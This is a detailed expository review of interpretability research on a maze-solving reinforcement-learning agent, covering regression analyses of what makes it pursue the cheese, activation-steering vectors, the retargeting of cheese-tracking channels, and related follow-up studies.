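The team published arrow plots of two mazes to show how much the cheese's distance from the corner can matter. In the first, the cheese is on the right-hand side, on a short branch off the route to the top right, and the mouse makes a four-square detour to reach it. In the second, the cheese is in the bottom left, two squares from the start but far from the top-right corner. The mouse ignores it and heads for the top right.

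The second piece of cheese is closer to the fork by both measures. It is two steps away instead of four, and 2 squares away in a straight line instead of about 2.8. If only closeness to the mouse mattered, an agent that takes the longer detour should also take the shorter one. Distance from the corner is the only feature in the three-factor model that favours the first maze, and it has the largest coefficient.

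The pair is an illustration, not a controlled test, because the team chose the two mazes and they also differ in other ways, including the arrangement of the walls. The agent does not always ignore cheese near the bottom of a maze, and seeds 26,307 and 95,942 are counterexamples.

One reader was surprised that the distance from the corner mattered so much, because the network's convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole image and so might be expected to treat cheese the same way wherever it is. Turner replied that by the same reasoning it would be surprising for the mouse to head for the top right at all. The architecture allows both effects. After the convolutional layers, the network flattens the remaining grid into a list of numbers and passes it through ordinary layers with a separate weight for every position, so the same signal can have a strong effect in one part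 of the image and a weak one in another.

Turner was confident that the relationship was real, but he did not strongly believe that the network uses the exact straight-line distance to the top-right square. The team used that distance to measure closeness to the corner, and the network may be responding to something correlated with it.

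## How well the distance effects survive further tests

The three distances in the three-factor model overlap. Two of them measure how far the cheese is from the decision square, one along the corridors and the other in a straight line, and when one is long the other usually is too. When Mini and colleagues published their four-factor regression in March 2023, a reader, Dan Braun, warned that the coefficients of correlated features are hard to interpret and that even their signs can be misleading. His example was the odd positive coefficient on the distance from the decision square to the 5×5 block. He suggested plotting the correlations and checking how much the coefficients change when the regression is fitted to different data.

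Grietzer and Turner did both in a follow-up analysis a month later, most of which went into an appendix of the paper. A statistician had told them that no quick and rigorous method existed for their situation. The next best thing was to add and remove features, see how the accuracy changed, and check whether any coefficients changed sign.

### Why correlated features are a problem

Features in a regression are multicollinear when they largely predict one another. Suppose that the path distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese were always equal once standardised. Coefficients of −0.5 and −0.5 would then give the same prediction in every maze as −1 and 0, or −1.5 and +0.5. The data would determine the sum of the two coefficients but not each one separately. One of them could therefore be positive even if a greater distance never made the agent more likely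 to get the cheese.

The path and straight-line distances to the cheese don't match perfectly in real mazes, so the data do favour one division of the effect between them over another, but a different sample can easily change that division. Mini and colleagues fitted the three-factor model to the 5×5 agent twice, once on 5,239 mazes and once on about 550. In the large sample, the coefficients were −0.577 for the path distance and −0.516 for the straight-line distance. In the small one they were −0.348 and −0.745, so the straight-line distance now looked about twice as important as the path. The two coefficients add up to −1.093 both times. The exact match is luck, but when features are correlated, the sum of their coefficients typically stays steady across samples while the division between them changes.

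The usual measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor. For feature $j$ it is

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the variation in feature $j$ that the other features can predict. If they predict none of it, the factor is 1. The uncertainty of a coefficient grows with the square root of the factor, so a factor of 4 roughly doubles the margin of error. Grietzer and Turner treated anything above 4 as a warning sign, though other rules of thumb put the line at 5 or 10.

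In the three-factor model, the variance inflation factors are 4.64 for the path distance to the cheese, 4.66 for the straight-line distance to the cheese, and 1.05 for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. Practically all of the overlap is between the two distances to the cheese, since their correlation of 0.886 gives a factor of about 4.65 by itself. The distance from the cheese to the corner is almost independent of both. Braun's objection therefore has little force against the corner effect in this model, but it does make it hard to tell how much of the effect of the cheese's distance from the fork is due to path distance and how much to straight-line distance.

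### Six features at once

Grietzer next put all six distances that had beaten the baseline on their own into a single regression with an L1 penalty, and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits of the mazes. The regression was right in 84.1% of held-out mazes. Each of the six has a negative coefficient when used alone, so a positive one here counts as a sign flip:

| Distance from the cheese to | Coefficient | Variance inflation factor |
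|---|---|---|
| Top-right square, straight line | −2.522 | 107.96 |
| Top-right 5×5 block, straight line | +0.282 | 107.52 |
| Top-right square, path | +1.142 | 7.88 |
| Top-right 5×5 block, path | −0.003 | 8.01 |
| Decision square, path | −1.200 | 5.43 |
| Decision square, straight line | −0.523 | 5.16 |

The variance inflation factors near 108 mean that the other features predict about 99% of the variation in each of the two straight-line distances to the corner, which are nearly the same measurement. This overlap makes the margins of error on their coefficients about ten times what they would be without it, so neither coefficient means much on its own, but together they are strongly negative.

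Two of the six coefficients flipped sign and one shrank almost to zero. The other three belong to the distances the team kept for the three-factor model. Grietzer repeated the test dozens of times and got the same result.

The tables in the follow-up and the paper differ in one entry. Grietzer's table has −0.523 for the straight-line distance to the cheese, while Mini and colleagues print 0.523. They also write that this distance was one of the three that didn't flip sign, which fits only the negative value. All the other numbers match, so the paper is most likely missing a minus sign.

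### A possible fourth influence

Cutting the features from six to three lowers the accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, or about 90 of 5,239 mazes. Adding only one feature to the three-factor model, the path distance from the cheese to the top-right square, brings the accuracy back to 84.1%. Its coefficient is again positive, at 1.099. Mini and colleagues take the flipped sign as a reason not to interpret the feature, and Grietzer adds that it matches no intuitive mechanism.

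The layout of the mazes suggests a simpler reading. The mazes have no loops, so the route from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, and its length is the sum of the paths from that square to the cheese and to the corner. The regression already includes the path to the cheese, so the route's length adds only the distance from the decision square to the corner. A positive coefficient then means that the agent is more likely to get the cheese when the corner is a longer walk away. When Grietzer adds this feature, the coefficient on the path to the cheese also changes from −0.577 to −1.211. This makes sense because the added route includes the path to the cheese, and part of the more negative coefficient has to offset that overlap.

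This is much the same effect as the odd fourth factor from March. When Grietzer included both features, the coefficient on the path feature fell from 1.099 to 0.038 and accuracy rose only to 84.5%. The two features seem to carry mostly the same information about how far the fork is from the corner.

The team calls the positive sign a statistical artefact. Multicollinearity can produce a misleading sign, but it doesn't usually improve predictions in mazes the regression hasn't seen. The small, repeatable gain suggests that the fork's distance from the corner matters a little. If the cheese tends to be far from the corner when the fork is, the two influences would partly cancel, which could be why the fork's position looked useless on its own.

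### Random subsets and dropped features

To check the signs further, Turner fitted regressions to 200 random subsets of the features. The coefficients for the path and straight-line distances to the cheese never changed sign. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times, and those for the remaining features did so many more times.

Mini and colleagues report the same test but say that none of the three effects ever changed sign. They describe the subsets as drawn from the six predictive features, whereas Turner described a larger set, so they may have rerun the test. A few sign changes would barely weaken the finding anyway, because the distance to the corner has a near-duplicate among the features. When a subset contains both, either coefficient can turn positive while their combined effect stays negative.

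Signs alone don't show how much a feature adds to the predictions. For that, the team removed features from the three-factor model and measured the accuracy again:

| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the path distance to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |
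| Without either distance to the cheese | 77.3% |

Removing the distance to the corner from the regression lowers its accuracy by 6.5 points, or about 340 mazes. Removing either of the distances to the cheese lowers it by less than one point, but removing both lowers it by 5.1. The two distances provide largely the same information, so the regression gives good evidence that the cheese's distance from the fork matters but poor evidence about which kind of distance matters.

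Grietzer thought it encouraging that removing the straight-line distance to the cheese lowered accuracy as much as removing the path distance, whose influence the team was already confident about. But the drop was only 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 mazes. The team averaged over many splits of the same mazes, which reduces the random variation from how the mazes were split, but not from which mazes were sampled.

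The team addressed that problem with a second batch of 10,000 runs. The ranking of the features and the pattern of sign flips stayed the same, but dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese no longer reduced accuracy. Grietzer was surprised and called this the biggest source of doubt about that effect. Mini and colleagues write only that their conclusions held on a second dataset, so the paper makes this effect look more secure than the team's results suggest.

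### Editing the maze by hand

All of these tests compare mazes that differ in many ways besides the three distances. Ulisse Mini had built a maze editor that let the team change the walls of a single maze and immediately see how the agent's moves changed. This allowed a more direct test of cause and effect.

In a published example, the cheese and the decision square are in the upper-left part of a large maze. The team rearranged the corridor between them to make the path to the cheese many steps longer. They moved neither the cheese nor the decision square, so the straight-line distances between these two and the corner stayed the same. The arrows at the decision square lead to the cheese when the path is short, but the policy is far less likely to go there when the path is long. According to Grietzer, edits of this kind reliably had this effect.

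This is better causal evidence than the regression because it rules out most other explanations. Both versions have the same maze size, the same cheese position in the image and the same distance from the cheese to the corner. The network's weights don't change either, and the same image always produces the same probabilities, so the difference can't come from random moves. But the edit has to change some walls, and the agent could be reacting to the new pattern of walls near the fork instead of the extra steps. That explanation would be implausible if many different edits gave the same result. The team describes its experience with such edits as extensive but not rigorous, and didn't publish a count of successes and failures.

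The team also edited mazes to change the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and says that this changed the agent's behaviour as expected. The straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese was harder to isolate. An editor has to move the cheese closer to the fork or farther from it, fold the corridor to keep the number of steps the same, and keep the cheese equally far from the corner. The team made only a few such edits, with mixed results.

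### The first move and the whole walk

Another advantage of the edited mazes is that the team looked at the probability of the first move towards the cheese from the decision square. The regressions use whether the mouse eventually reached the cheese, which also depends on everything that happens after the fork.

Suppose an agent always prefers the cheese at the fork, but on each later step has a 95% chance of moving the right way. If one wrong step were enough to lose the cheese, it would get cheese two steps away about 90% of the time and cheese ten steps away only about 60% of the time. Path distance would have a negative coefficient even though it had no influence on the agent's choice. The real effect must be smaller, since a mouse can turn back after a wrong step. But some of the path coefficient could still arise because longer walks have more chances to go wrong.

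This possibility doesn't affect the edited mazes, where the longer path already lowers the probability of the first step. So path length influences the choice itself, even if the regression overstates the effect. The first-move probabilities also avoid the noise of single runs, which can easily hide a small effect like that of the straight-line distance to the cheese.

### Thirteen networks

The results so far are for the 5×5 agent. Mini and colleagues checked whether other networks shared its tendencies by fitting the three-factor model separately to each of the 13 networks with training regions from 3×3 to 15×15. They used about 550 mazes for each network, roughly a tenth of the main sample.

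| Distance | Negative | Zero | Positive | Range of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 13 | 0 | 0 | −2.286 to −1.212 |
| Decision square to cheese, path | 13 | 0 | 0 | −1.606 to −0.276 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 9 | 3 | 1 | −0.745 to +0.150 |

If the signs were random, all 13 would be negative about once in 8,000 tries. The distance from the cheese to the corner also has the largest coefficient in 12 of the 13 networks. The exception is the 6×6 network, where the coefficient for the path to the cheese is larger.

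The corner coefficient is harder to interpret for networks with wide training regions. The team describes removing only mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 block. The 10×10 network was also trained with cheese up to ten squares from the edges, and many of those positions stay in the sample, so its coefficient may partly reflect the difference between familiar and unfamiliar positions. The 3×3 and 4×4 networks don't have this problem, and their corner coefficients of −1.935 and −1.438 are no weaker than the rest.

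Nine of the ten coefficients for the straight-line distance to the cheese are negative, but this is limited evidence that the distance itself matters. Three of the nine are closer to zero than −0.12, and the L1 penalty makes small negative values more likely than small positive ones even if the distance has no influence of its own. When two features are strongly correlated, splitting a negative effect between two negative coefficients incurs a smaller penalty than making one very negative and the other positive.

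### Differences between training runs

Mini and colleagues had only one network per region size, so they couldn't separate the effect of region size from chance differences between training runs. For instance, the coefficient on the path to the cheese goes from −0.348 in the 5×5 network to −1.606 in the 6×6 network. A slightly larger region is unlikely to explain such a big change, which could also come from the small samples or from differences between the two runs.

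The best evidence on how much runs can differ comes from another maze experiment, reported in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023). It followed up on the result that an agent trained to reach a yellow line prefers a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that, in the original test, shrinking the picture to 64×64 pixels made the line invisible to the agent in about half of the mazes and the gem in about a fifth, so the agent often couldn't have gone for the line on sight.

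They then built a simpler version in which every maze is 5×5, both objects are always visible, and there are no dead ends, so the mouse can reach either object without crossing the other. Training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, which made it feasible to train more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on.

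Of the first 100 agents, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several that navigated well had no preference. When the choice was between the yellow gem and a green line, many went for the line and others for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how the image encodes colour. The network receives separate red, green and blue values for each pixel, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can learn to find the yellow line from either value, and training rewards both equally. On a plain black background, where textures couldn't favour one colour, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one.

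In a larger run, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 choices between two objects, with 1,000 mazes per choice. A few agents behaved unlike any of the others. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, and another did worse than random movement when both lines were a pure red, green or blue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek estimate that about 1 in 500 agents is such an outlier. They searched a large table of results for anything unusual, so it isn't surprising that they found something, but a strong preference over 1,000 mazes is very unlikely to be due to chance variation in testing.

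The 5×5 agent is unlikely to be such a rare outlier, and the 13 networks agree on two of the three distances, which makes it even less likely. Turner also says that networks Ulisse Mini retrained with the same design behaved similarly, though he gives no figures. Ordinary variation is a bigger concern. If the seed alone can determine whether an agent finds a line by its red or its green, it could plausibly also determine how much weight an agent gives to path distance relative to straight-line distance, which were correlated for most of training. This remains a guess, because the colour study tested neither distance and its mazes are too small to show much about long walks.

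### How strong the evidence is for each distance

The cheese's straight-line distance from the corner has the strongest statistical support. It is nearly independent of the other two distances, removing it worsens the predictions by far the most, and its coefficient is negative in every network. The team's edits also support this effect, but the published controlled pair tests path length. Cheese near the corner therefore very likely attracts the agent more, but it is less certain that the network responds to this particular distance.

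The regression alone would be weak evidence for an effect of path length from the decision square to the cheese, because straight-line distance can almost replace path length and longer walks offer more chances for error. But when the edited mazes change the path length without moving the cheese, the agent's first move also changes. Together with the 13 negative coefficients, this makes the path effect about as well established as the corner effect, though its size is uncertain.

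The evidence is weaker for an effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Including this distance improved the predictions slightly in one batch of mazes and not at all in the next, its coefficient is zero or positive in four networks, and the few edits gave mixed results. Grietzer and Turner called the evidence weak but suggestive, and Turner said he would no longer make it a headline result. Yet in the main text of the later paper, Mini and colleagues conclude from this effect that visual closeness to cheese "perceptually" activates the agent's pursuit of it. That conclusion is too strong, because the effect disappeared in the team's own second batch of mazes.

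## How the network represents the cheese and the corner

The regressions and the hand-edited mazes relate what is in the picture to what the mouse does, but they don't show what happens inside the network. For example, the 5×5 agent is less likely to go to cheese that is far from the corner. The network might detect that cheese only weakly, or it might detect all cheese equally well but give that cheese less weight, and either would produce the same moves.

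Researchers can intervene on the activations to tell such explanations apart. They stop the network partway through processing an image, change some of the numbers it has computed, and let it finish. The image and the network's weights stay the same, so any change in the move probabilities must come from the changed numbers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between an activation and the cheese, because a network can compute things that its later layers never use. But an edit can put the network in a state that no maze would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

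Mini and colleagues made their edits about halfway through the 5×5 agent's network, after 8 of its 15 convolutional layers. By then the network has turned the image into 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations, or 32,768 activations in total. Each channel is still a coarse map of the image, and one activation covers about one and a half maze squares in each direction. According to Turner, the team tried its first edit at every available layer and chose the one where the effect looked interesting.

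### The cheese vector

That first edit was Turner's idea. The team ran the network on two images of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, with the mouse on its starting square in both. The cheese vector is the difference between the two sets of activations:

$$v = A(\text{cheese, mouse at start}) - A(\text{no cheese, mouse at start})$$

If a network had only two activations at this layer, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). With the mouse in the top-right corner of the same maze, the activations might normally be (0, 0). Subtracting the vector would change them to (−1, −1), and the network would compute its move from those values instead. The team computed one vector per maze and subtracted it at every square.

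The vector is the difference that the cheese makes to the activations on the starting square, so subtracting it there trivially gives the activations without cheese. The team points out that this need not hold once the mouse has moved, because the vector still comes from the starting square.

Subtracting the vector is less accurate the more the cheese's contribution to the activations varies with the mouse's position. Convolutional layers spread information only a short way at a time. At this depth, cheese in the middle of the image can affect at most a 10×10 patch of each grid, and cheese in a corner only a 5×5 patch. The mouse also affects only a limited area. If this area doesn't overlap the cheese's, either when the mouse is at the start or when it is on its current square, then subtracting the vector removes the cheese's contribution exactly. The edit therefore assumes less than it first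 appears to, and its success is most informative when the mouse is close to the cheese.

Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision square in 100 mazes. Subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of moving towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving towards the top-right corner rose substantially, while the probability of turning back or staying put barely changed. The move towards the cheese became noticeably more likely in only one maze, by 0.005.

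To check whether any disturbance of this size would stop the mouse from going to the cheese, the team added random numbers of similar magnitude to the same activations. This made the policy incoherent, with short arrows pointing in all directions, whereas subtracting the cheese vector left the mouse navigating competently to the corner. As a second control, the team applied the cheese vector from seed 0 to seed 3, a much smaller maze with its cheese in a different part of the picture, and it had no effect.

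### Hiding the cheese

The team first thought that the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it had almost no effect. Changing the size of the subtraction or addition also made little difference.

Grietzer suggested that the vector affects the network's ability to detect cheese in one part of the picture. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, while adding it would only confirm the cheese the network had already detected. This explains why adding the vector failed, and predicts that a vector from one maze will work in another if the cheese is in the same place.

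As predicted, the vector from seed 0 also made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, where the cheese is in the same position in the image but the walls are different. The vector often transferred when the cheese was up to two squares away horizontally and vertically from its position in seed 0, but usually not beyond that. Two squares is only about one cell of the 16×16 grid, so a map this coarse should tolerate roughly that much shift. The transfer despite different walls is more informative, because a vector that depended heavily on the layout around the cheese shouldn't have transferred at all.

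The team also compared the edited network with the unedited network in a maze without cheese. The arrows were practically identical in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese approximates the vector's effect well but doesn't fully explain it.

Turner predicted with 80% confidence that the method would clearly work on at least 7 of the other 14 networks, which had different training regions. After testing them, Turner reported that it worked on practically all of them. The fixed-corner agent never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to remove, and the 2×2 agent does so too rarely to tell whether the method worked. The result for the 14×14 agent was less clear. Adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in the 6×6 agent in seed 0, so addition doesn't always fail. Turner and others soon used similar vectors to steer language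 models, starting with GPT-2-XL in May 2023.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The cheese vector contains a number for every activation, so it doesn't show which parts of the network matter. Grietzer looked through the channels it changed and noticed channel 55, whose activations are around 0.6 where the cheese is and mostly negative elsewhere, at around −0.2. When he set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse became reliably but only slightly less drawn to the cheese, and its behaviour didn't otherwise change.

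He and Turner then went through all 128 channels by eye and found 11, including channel 55, with a patch of positive activations that follows the cheese around the maze. They hypothesised that these channels influence the mouse's moves only through the position of the cheese in the image.

The team tested this by resampling, which means replacing some of the network's activations with ones it computed for another maze. Suppose the mouse is in maze A. The team generates a maze B with different walls, runs the network on it, and saves the activations of the 11 channels. It then runs the network on maze A and swaps in the saved activations halfway through. If the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, the swap shouldn't affect the mouse's moves. If the cheese is somewhere else in maze B, the mouse should behave as if the cheese in maze A had moved there.

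Mini and colleagues tested the swap across 200 mazes. It changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The position of the cheese accounts for most of the effect. But the hypothesis predicts no change when the position is the same, so the channels must also carry other information that influences the moves.

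These swaps are more natural than most edits because the network produced the replacement activations from a real maze. The combination is still artificial, since 11 channels have activations from one maze and 117 have activations from another.

In the published examples, when the swapped-in activations came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to that spot. It usually went to the top right even when they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right. The mouse therefore treats a relocated cheese signal much as it treats real cheese, which it also tends to ignore when the cheese is far from the top-right corner.

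A second test included a control with 11 randomly chosen channels from the other 117. In each of 30 mazes, the team swapped the activations at every open square and measured how much the move probabilities changed on average:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

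The cheese's position matters for the cheese-tracking channels and hardly at all for the others. But even with the cheese in the same place, swapping the cheese-tracking channels disturbed the policy more than swapping the random ones. Turner found these results somewhat weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were right.

Mini and colleagues suspect that they had picked channels that strongly influence moves in general. Comparing two single channels supports this. Swapping channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it in a random place, while swapping channel 52, chosen at random, changed them by 0.06% both times. The percentages are small because they average over the entire maze. Most corridors allow only one sensible move, so a swap that reverses the choice at a single important fork hardly affects the average. The decision-square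 test is therefore more informative, but the team reports the random-channel control only for the average.

### Redirecting the mouse with a single activation

If channel 55 maps where the cheese is, editing it should send the mouse somewhere else. Turner set one activation in the channel to 5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation.

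This retargeting worked reliably in the top half of seed 0 and less well in the bottom half. When the team edited all 11 channels in three randomly drawn mazes, one of them didn't respond. Turner estimated off the cuff that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

The negative activations in channel 55 don't seem to matter much. The team replaced the channel with an artificial version that was −0.2 everywhere except at the target, and the mouse went to the target much as before. It was only slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement removed the positive activations there.

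To measure retargeting across whole mazes, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn, and computed what they call the normalized path probability. For a target $t$ steps from the start, it is

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse makes the correct move $a_i$ on square $s_i$ of the direct path. The product is the chance that the mouse walks straight to the target without a wrong step. Taking the $t$-th root turns it into an average probability per step (a geometric mean), so that long paths don't score lower merely for being long.

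On 13×13 mazes, the average over all open squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set an activation in each of the 11 channels to 1.0. These are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target in about 1.3% of runs, and at 0.695 in about 2.6%.

The measure can also be high when the mouse usually takes the wrong turn at a fork. If nine steps of a ten-step path each have a probability of 0.99, but the mouse takes the correct turn at the only fork just 5% of the time, the path still scores 0.73. The averages are therefore more useful for comparing edits than for judging how well any one edit controls the mouse.

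Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese besides the 11 channels. The weak effect of zeroing channel 55 also suggests that the network stores the cheese's position in several places. But the edits are crude, which could explain part of the gap. Real cheese changes a patch of activations in each channel, in a pattern that the later layers received throughout training, whereas the edit sets one activation per channel to a value chosen by hand.

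Retargeting gets harder as the target gets farther from the direct route between the start and the top-right corner. The average probability per step is about 0.9 for squares on that route and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away. The mouse is also less likely to visit those distant squares in the unedited network, so Mini and colleagues compared the two networks. On average, the edit raised the probability at every distance.

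This result bears on whether the network detects distant cheese weakly or gives it less weight. The edit inserts an equally strong signal wherever the target is, so weak detection in the earlier layers can't explain why the signal has less effect far from the route to the corner. At least part of the difference must arise in the second half of the network. But a target far from the route also requires a longer detour, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of closeness to the corner from that of path length.

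The effect of maze size is less clear. Turner had the impression that the mouse was harder to retarget in small mazes, but in the paper's measurements the average path probability falls as mazes get larger. Both may be right, because every square in a small maze is close to the route to the corner and easy to reach anyway, so the path probability can be high even if the edit changes little.

### A belief about the cheese or a drive to reach it

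The team described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader objected that it might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change the agent's information about its location, not how much the agent wants it.

Replying in the discussion of the work by Mini and colleagues, Turner said the phrase was shorthand for a part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target, which follows the cheese if there is any. On that definition, a channel that supplies the target's location is part of the motivation, and changing the location changes the motivation. He added that any motivation must consist of simpler operations that don't look like motivation on their own, so anyone who looks closely will always be tempted to ask where the real motivation is.

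Grietzer gave a different reason. He thought that the channels start separate computations, each of which favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. If so, the rest of the network doesn't rely on a single record of the cheese's location. Some evidence supports this. Although editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, and Ulisse Mini found signs that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. The team acknowledged that this evidence was limited, and said that it didn't yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the channels.

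Most of the experiments fit the reader's description at least as well as the team's. Subtracting the cheese vector resembles hiding the cheese, and resampling resembles moving it. One would expect an edit to a drive to make the 5×5 agent seek cheese more strongly in general without changing the cheese's apparent position, and none of the edits does this. Adding the cheese vector was the closest attempt, and it failed. Turner's definition is reasonable, but it makes the claim about motivation weaker than it sounds. The experiments identify a signal that the network uses to find the cheese, but not where the network weighs the cheese against the corner.

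The reader also doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent, because it is hard to predict how a changed belief will affect an agent that makes complicated plans. Turner agreed and said he was more interested in how training forms motivations than in retargeting advanced systems.

### The top-right vector

All the edits described so far concern the cheese. Turner had looked for other useful vectors in January 2023 and failed. A colleague argued that if the method were as general as Turner claimed, the maze network should have more than one useful vector, so Turner gave himself a day to find another.

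Grietzer had observed that the mouse is more strongly attracted to the top right when the top-right open square is closer to the extreme corner of the game grid. So Turner took a maze and opened a corridor to that corner. An isolated open square there didn't work, because the mouse had to be able to reach it. The top-right vector is the activations for the modified maze minus those for the original, with the mouse at the start and the cheese in the same place in both. The formula in the paper's main text subtracts in the opposite order and leaves the cheese out of one maze, but a caption in the appendix gives the same order as Turner.

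Turner's first attempt worked, though he had given it only a 30% chance. In seed 0, the unedited agent stops well below the corner, but with the vector added it went all the way up to the corner. Mini and colleagues also found that adding the vector made the agent more likely to move towards the corner at the decision squares of 100 mazes.

Turner also varied the strength of the vector. In seed 0, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the whole vector had a strong one. Adding five or ten times the vector made little further difference. At twenty times, the policy broke down and the mouse was drawn down and to the left throughout the maze. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and it had no effect in seed 1, a 3×3 maze.

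Subtracting the vector didn't make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew why. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that adding the vector raises this priority. If that were the full explanation, subtracting the vector should lower the priority and make the mouse less likely to go there.

Grietzer's explanation of the cheese vector may apply here too. The two mazes differ only in the new corridor, so the vector may mostly signal to the later layers that there is an open path at that point in the picture. Adding it would make the mouse head for a corridor that isn't there, while subtracting it in a maze without such a corridor would remove nothing.

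The way the vector transfers between mazes supports this reading. The vector from seed 0 drew the mouse to the top right in seed 2, and in seed 28 it pulled the mouse up and then right, though not quite to the corner. But when Turner added the vector from seed 1 in seed 60, a much larger maze, the mouse went to the middle. Small mazes sit in the centre of the picture, so the top-right corner of a 3×3 maze is close to the middle of a large one. The vector seems to represent a place in the picture rather than the top right of whatever maze the mouse is in.

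When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and was more strongly attracted to the corner. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the edits didn't interfere with each other. This may be because each vector mainly changes a different part of the 16×16 grids, one around the cheese and the other in the top right, though these parts would overlap when the cheese is near the corner.

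### Later studies of maze and Heist agents

Later work helps show how much these findings depend on the layer, the method and the game. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) examines earlier layers of one of the pretrained maze networks. In the first convolutional layer, some channels respond to walls, paths and corners, but none responds specifically to the mouse or the cheese. In the next block, some channels respond specifically to the mouse, but none responds only to the cheese.

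They suggest that the network may ignore the cheese at this stage because the cheese's position varied so little in training, or that the picture may be too coarse there. Their other analysis points to a simpler explanation, which is that information about the cheese is already in the first layer but spread over many channels, so a search for one cheese channel would miss it. When they grouped that layer's outputs by their values across all channels at once, the points around the cheese were separated from the walls and floor. At the layer with channel 55, the same method produced little that they could interpret.

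Trim and Grayston also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contribute most to the network's output. In a maze without cheese, the agent moved up with a probability of over 80%. To check whether it merely preferred to move up, they built a maze in which the agent had to step left to make progress, and it chose left with a probability of 96%. When the cheese was in the bottom left, the saliency map highlighted the mouse and a broad area in the top right but barely highlighted the cheese.

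If the corner were a stop on the way to the cheese, a mouse that had reached it should then head for the cheese. When they placed the mouse in the corner, it had about a 51% probability of moving down and less than a 10% probability of moving towards the cheese. This counts against the idea, but like most of their results, it comes from a single maze.

A master's project at the University of Cape Town used Heist, another Procgen game, to study what happens when an agent has several targets. In Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open locks on the way to a gem. The network had 5 convolutional layers instead of 15.

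This network has no obvious equivalent of the cheese channels. In a T-shaped maze, the researchers placed each key and the gem in turn at the same spot and compared the activations as the agent walked towards it. The same channels responded to all four objects. Their average activations rose and fell together along the walk, with correlations of about 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in the next, but the level differed for each object.

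If the level determines the target, shifting it should change the target. The researchers built a cross-shaped maze with no locks, so the agent could go to any object first, and added the same number to every activation in one layer. Without the shift, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. Steering vectors like those from the cheese experiments were much less effective.

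In Heist, strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the remaining arm every time, although it was free to enter the others. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so this result is better evidence of how the network works than the large shifts are.

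In the maze network, by contrast, replacing the negative values in channel 55 with a constant had little effect. The Heist researchers also stress that the maze network has dedicated cheese channels, while theirs reuses the same channels for every object. They take this as a sign that networks with one target may represent it differently from how networks with several targets represent theirs. But their network was also much smaller, and most of their results come from a single training snapshot, so the number of targets may not be the reason for the difference.

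## Whether the behaviour shows competing goals

Mini and colleagues conclude that the 5×5 agent can pursue at least two objectives, the cheese and the top-right corner, and that the maze determines which one it pursues. Their regressions do show that the outcome depends on the maze. But an agent with a single goal, or with no goal in any strong sense, could also reach the cheese more often in some mazes than in others. The main explanations predict different things at the decision square:

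| Explanation | What the mouse should do at the fork | Which distances should matter |
|---|---|---|
| One misgeneralized goal, the corner | Take the branch to the corner in every maze | None |
| Two goals of fixed value, with time discounting | Take the branch with the higher discounted value | Path distances only |
| Several drives that depend on the situation (shards) | Go to the cheese more often in mazes that resemble those where this earned reward in training | Any distance that was typically short when the mouse got its reward |
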